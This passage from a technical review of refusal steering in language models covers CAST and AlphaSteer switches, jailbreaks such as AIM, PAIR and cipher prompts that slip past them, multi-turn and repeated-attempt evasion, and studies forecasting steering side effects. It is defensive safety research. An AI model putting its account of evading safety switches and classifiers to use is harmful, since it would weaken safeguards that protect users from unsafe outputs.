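All of these switches depend on harmful requests looking different from harmless ones. Jailbreaks are designed to hide that difference, and Goyal and Daumé found that the activations of disguised requests were close to those of harmless ones.

In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, CAST failed against a disguised attack called AIM, which tells the model to play a character with no moral limits. Unsteered Qwen refused 25% of AIM prompts, and CAST didn't change that figure, so its condition seems to have missed them all. On two other attacks, PAIR and ReNeLLM, CAST raised refusals from 19% and 4% to 99% and 100%. Steering every prompt stopped all three attacks completely, so the refusal vector was strong enough, and CAST failed on AIM because of its condition.

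AlphaSteer has the same weakness, but in a milder form because it has no threshold. In the example with two coordinates, a disguised harmful request at (3, 0.4) would receive a push of 0.2r, which may be too weak to make the model refuse. On Llama, AlphaSteer did worst on requests written in code or cipher, of which Llama refused 63%. That is much better than zero, but Llama again refused 100% when every prompt was steered.

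The attacks in these tests also didn't target the switch. An attacker who knows about it can look for wording that gets past both the switch and the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier used as a switch probably shares the known vulnerability of such classifiers to jailbreaks. A switch that reads only the latest message is especially vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns, since each message may look innocent by itself.

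A switch based on Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal might be harder to fool, since some jailbreaks leave that signal largely intact.

### What a good switch would achieve

Suppose a switch flags 2% of harmless prompts and misses 10% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 prompts, depending on how many are harmful.

| Harmful prompts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are harmless |
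|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 19 | 30% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 16 | 8% |

When harmful prompts are rare, most of the prompts that the switch steers are harmless, even though it correctly leaves 98% of harmless prompts unsteered.

We can combine the middle row with O'Brien and colleagues' results for the strongest single-feature setting on Phi-3 Mini. Without steering, the model would refuse about 29 of the 50 harmful prompts. Always-on steering would raise this to 48 but also cause about 590 extra refusals among the 950 harmless prompts. With the switch, the model would refuse 46 harmful prompts and only about 12 more harmless ones than without steering. The average loss on GSM8K would shrink from 47 points to less than one.

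Both kinds of error can be worse than these averages imply. If 2% of a company's harmless traffic is mathematics, a switch that flags every mathematics problem and nothing else has a false alarm rate of 2%. The average would look good even though users with mathematics problems got a badly damaged model.

Missed prompts are a similar problem, because a disguise that gets an unsafe prompt past the switch may also get it past the model's own refusals. If the unsteered model would have answered all five missed prompts, the switch delivers 14 of the 19 extra refusals that always-on steering would have produced, instead of 17. That is 74% of the gain, almost the same as the 73% that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier preserved. Their result is therefore consistent with a classifier that missed about 10% of unsafe prompts, nearly all of which the unsteered model would have answered, but it is equally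 consistent with one that missed 27% at random.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each new disguise has an independent 10% chance of getting past the switch, the chance that at least one gets past is 65% after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the switch, but no more often than it would without steering.

An operator could reduce that risk by steering mildly on every prompt and strongly on flagged ones. A harmful request that wasn't flagged would then still be steered somewhat toward refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, O'Brien and colleagues found mild settings that increased refusals with little loss of accuracy. SKOP or COAST might reduce that loss further, but neither has results for strengthening refusal, and none of these studies tested mild steering on every prompt together with strong steering on flagged ones.

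## Predicting side effects before steering

An operator can't test everything a refusal vector might change. A thorough evaluation takes thousands of answers and a judge to score them, and each new vector needs its own evaluation. If operators could predict which behaviours were most likely to change, they could test those first and discard the worst vectors early. Two papers from the summer of 2026 attempt such predictions, one for dense vectors and one for sparse features.

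### A matrix of side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering for one behaviour changes many others. They listed 67 behaviours, from thoroughness and humour to strictness in refusing, and built a difference-in-means vector for each in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour.

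They tested each vector on 96 prompts, 16 of them borderline requests that a model might refuse. They used five strengths, from steering against the behaviour to steering towards it, all within the range where the text remained intact. Four answers to each prompt at each strength made 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

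The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry is the slope of the measured behaviour's score against steering strength, averaged over the prompts. For example, if steering for thoroughness at the five strengths gives average scores for admitting uncertainty of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the slope is 0.1 per step.

Only 47 to 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and the analysis uses only their rows. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs were coupled (the slope differed significantly from zero), so a typical vector had 22 to 33 side effects. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full steering range, so steering in only one direction would produce about half of that. Random directions moved scores by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times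 the usual strength, though this check covered six entries of the matrix.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Vectors tend to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, whatever their intended purpose. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports something similar in a larger model, where vectors for five traits all mainly made the model act more autonomously. Safety behaviours follow the pattern less consistently. For four core safety behaviours, it accounts for 60% of the effects in Qwen but only a little over 40% in the Gemma models. An operator therefore can't assume that a vector that doesn't change the length and detail of answers won't change refusal.

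### Why similarity is a poor safety check

A common shortcut is to compute the cosine similarity between a new vector and the refusal direction, and to treat a low value as a sign that the vector will have little effect on refusal. The same check can be applied to any two behaviours, but cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives a single number for two separate effects: that of steering the first behaviour on the second, and that of steering the second on the first.

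Steering for one behavior can strengthen a second behavior even when steering for the second weakens the first. On Gemma 3 4B, steering for thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26%. They retested 182 of these pairs more strictly, and 174 still showed opposite signs. A symmetric measure gives the same prediction in both directions, so it must get one of the two signs wrong for these pairs.

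Asymmetry can't be the whole problem, because a symmetric measure that was otherwise correct would still get 87% to 91% of the signs right among these pairs. On behaviours held out of the fit, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in coupling, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. The best version differed between models, so an operator would need the measured matrix to know which one to use.

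Comparing vectors with the refusal direction did no better. If this check worked, vectors more similar to the refusal direction would increase refusal more, but the correlations between similarity and change in refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models. With about 50 vectors per model, these figures are imprecise, but the confidence intervals exclude any correlation above 0.19. Low similarity is therefore no evidence that a vector does not affect refusal. This matters because even vectors for harmless goals can lower refusal.

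Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite: in five of their six models, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed the success of one jailbreak. But they tested far fewer vectors, and they measured harmful answers under attack, while Ong and colleagues measured strictness mostly on prompts that gave the model no reason to refuse. Similarity may help predict how steering affects some attacks but still be a poor general check.

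Correcting for overlap between steering vectors can also help when the overlap is heavy. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered a small Llama model towards one of four values in answers about climate policy, such as social justice or duties to future generations. They corrected each push for its overlap with the other three vectors. Judges then compared steered with unsteered answers. With the correction, the gap between how often they saw more of the intended value and how often they saw more of the others grew from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points, mostly because the figure for the other values fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Since 50% means no change, the correction mainly made the model emphasise those values less than it did without steering.

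Removing the overlap between two behaviours' steering vectors doesn't always remove a side effect, because a model can learn in training that the behaviours go together. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character explained science in the manner of a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Without steering, the trained model never discouraged friendships. Steering it towards the rubber-duck style made it do so in up to 70% of answers, and in up to 60% after the researchers removed the overlap. The same steering had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The 70% and 60% figures are the highest across many layers and steering strengths, so they are better evidence that the coupling exists than of how strong it is.

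### Forecasting the sign of an effect

Ong and colleagues replace the similarity check with a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. It needs only answers from the unsteered model, between 1,288 and 2,039 of them, with their activations and the judge's scores. There are three steps:

1. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the activation at a later layer.
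2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steering layer, four or five layers earlier.
3. For a steering vector vᵢ, compute (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ.

Wvᵢ estimates the effect of steering at the later layer, and the dot product estimates how much that effect would change the probe's score for behaviour j. Steering should increase the behaviour if the result is positive and reduce it if the result is negative.

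Suppose the steering vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the one for admitting uncertainty is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, which suggests that steering toward either trait also increases the other. Suppose also that the probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.5), the probe for admitting uncertainty is (0.5, 0.5), and W doubles the second coordinate.

- Steering for thoroughness: the push stays at (1, 0), and its product with the uncertainty probe is 0.5, so the model should admit uncertainty more.
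- Steering for admitting uncertainty: the push becomes (0.6, 1.6), and its product with the thoroughness probe is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the model should be less thorough.

The signs differ, as they did on Gemma. Without W, the second product would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the forecast would have the wrong sign.

To test the method on new vectors, the researchers held out each steered behaviour in turn and compared the predicted ranking of its side effects with the measured one. The average rank correlation was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91. On the four core safety behaviours, which matter most to someone working on refusal, the correlation was only 0.18 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 on Qwen, though four behaviours are too few for a precise estimate.

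The table shows how often the forecast had the right sign. An effect counts as flagged if its predicted size is in the top tenth, and as large if its measured size is in the top tenth. All figures are percentages.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged effects with the right sign | 68 | 78 | 71 |
| The same, using cosine similarity | 66 | 75 | 67 |
| Large effects that were flagged | 19 | 23 | 18 |
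| Large, flagged effects with the right sign | 90 | 97 | 91 |

Always guessing the more common sign would be right 50% to 58% of the time, so the forecast is clearly informative. But its advantage over the older cosine similarity check in predicting the sign of flagged effects is small enough to be chance, so an operator would lose little by using cosine similarity for that purpose. The new method is better at ranking side effects, and it also covers behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

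### What 20 warnings are worth

Suppose an operator forecasts 200 possible side effects and gets warnings about the 20 predicted to be largest. At 68% to 78% accuracy, 14 to 16 of those warnings have the right sign and 4 to 6 have the wrong one. If the operator is warned that the model will refuse more, there is roughly a one in four chance that it will refuse less.

By the same definition, 20 of the 200 effects are large. The list includes about 4 of them, twice as many as a random choice would, and the forecast usually gets their signs right. It misses the other 16 or so. Flagging 100 effects instead of 20 would catch 12 to 14 of the large ones, but the operator would then have to test half of all the effects. The list is useful for deciding what to test first, but behaviours that aren't on it still need testing.

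The forecast also saves little data when there is only one refusal vector to test. Measuring that vector's side effects directly takes 1,920 answers, about as many as the forecast needs for its probes and map, so someone with a single vector might as well measure them. The forecast saves more when there are many candidates, because the same probes and map work for all of them. Ong and colleagues point out that it learns from about a hundredth of the data that a full matrix needs, but a full matrix covers 67 vectors.

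For that purpose, the length of Wv may be more useful than the individual warnings. Ranking vectors by this length predicted their total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Part of the correlation arises because the researchers had steered the more disruptive vectors less strongly. After they adjusted for steering strength, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the 0.27 could be due to chance.

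Operators of these three models have a better option because the researchers released the matrices. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, so operators can rank behaviours by their average sensitivity. Two or three of the top five in this ranking are among the most affected, compared with one or two for the forecast. Operators can also find the measured vector most similar to the new one and copy its side effects. This gave rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52, so cosine similarity is of some use once there are measurements to copy.

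All of these figures depend on a language model's scores. A second judge agreed closely with the first. But when one researcher rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement met the team's preset standard on only four.

### Side effects of sparse features

Predicting side effects could save more work with sparse autoencoders than with difference-in-means vectors. A difference-in-means vector comes from data the operator chose, while a sparse autoencoder provides thousands of ready-made directions, too many to test in practice. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan tried to predict the side effects of steering with 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

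The inputs are statistics that Duan computed without steering:

- Geometry: the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, and how closely the decoder vector resembles its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
- Activity: how often the feature is active, and how its activity is spread over different texts.
- Company: which other features are active at the same time.
- Direct effect on words: how strongly, and how broadly, the decoder vector changes the next-token scores under the logit lens.

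Duan then added each decoder vector once, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, and measured its stability and collateral spread. Stability is the average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄), where Δᵢ is the change in next-token scores on passage i and Δ̄ is the average change. It is close to 1 if the vector changes the scores in nearly the same direction on every passage. Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05.

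On held-out features, the rank correlation between predicted and measured spread was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. For stability, the correlations were 0.55, 0.59, 0.40 and 0.45. How often a feature is active predicted almost nothing by itself. Crowding among decoder vectors was the best single predictor in GPT-2, while the direct effect on words best predicted spread in Llama.

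Duan also used the forecast to sort unseen features into clean and messy groups, then steered with both on new passages. In Llama, the clean group disturbed 26% fewer later features than the messy group for the same effect on the output, but was no more stable. In Pythia, the clean group was more stable, with no confirmed reduction in the number of later features disturbed. The clean group did better on both measures in GPT-2, but disturbed only 4% fewer later features in Gemma. When Duan repeated the Llama test with a dictionary four times as large, the reduction in disturbed features was no longer statistically significant. Someone choosing between refusal features would therefore have to check the forecast on their own model and dictionary before relying on it.

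Steering strength is another reason for caution, because the clean group's advantage in spread disappeared in GPT-2 when Duan doubled the strength. Refusal steering disturbs the model far more than this test did, since it usually acts on every token rather than just the last one.

### What the forecasts leave out

Neither method predicts losses in knowledge or reasoning. The 67 behaviours include thoroughness and checking one's own work, but not whether an answer is correct, so a steered model could get an MMLU question wrong without any change in these behaviours. Duan's spread measure counts disturbed features, and nobody has shown that steering a feature with a low count lowers GSM8K scores less. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a later paper on sparse features, predicts how strongly a feature must be steered, but not what else the steering changes. For now, finding such losses requires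 steering the model and testing it, as Yang and colleagues did.

The forecasts also provide little evidence about jailbreaks. Duan's passages contain no requests for a model to refuse, and Ong and colleagues used borderline requests rather than disguised attacks, on which steering affects safety most. Their probes are trained only on the unsteered model's behavior. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, the unsteered model never discouraged friendships, so a probe would have had no examples of that behavior to train on.

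The dense method could in principle also predict steering's effect on reasoning. An operator could train a probe to predict whether the unsteered model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct, then compute the probe's product with Wv for each candidate refusal vector. Ong and colleagues found that most of their forecasting error came from the probes, which are trained to detect a behaviour in ordinary text and then applied to steered text. This transfer would probably be harder still for a correctness probe, because steering can cause mistakes that the unsteered model never makes.
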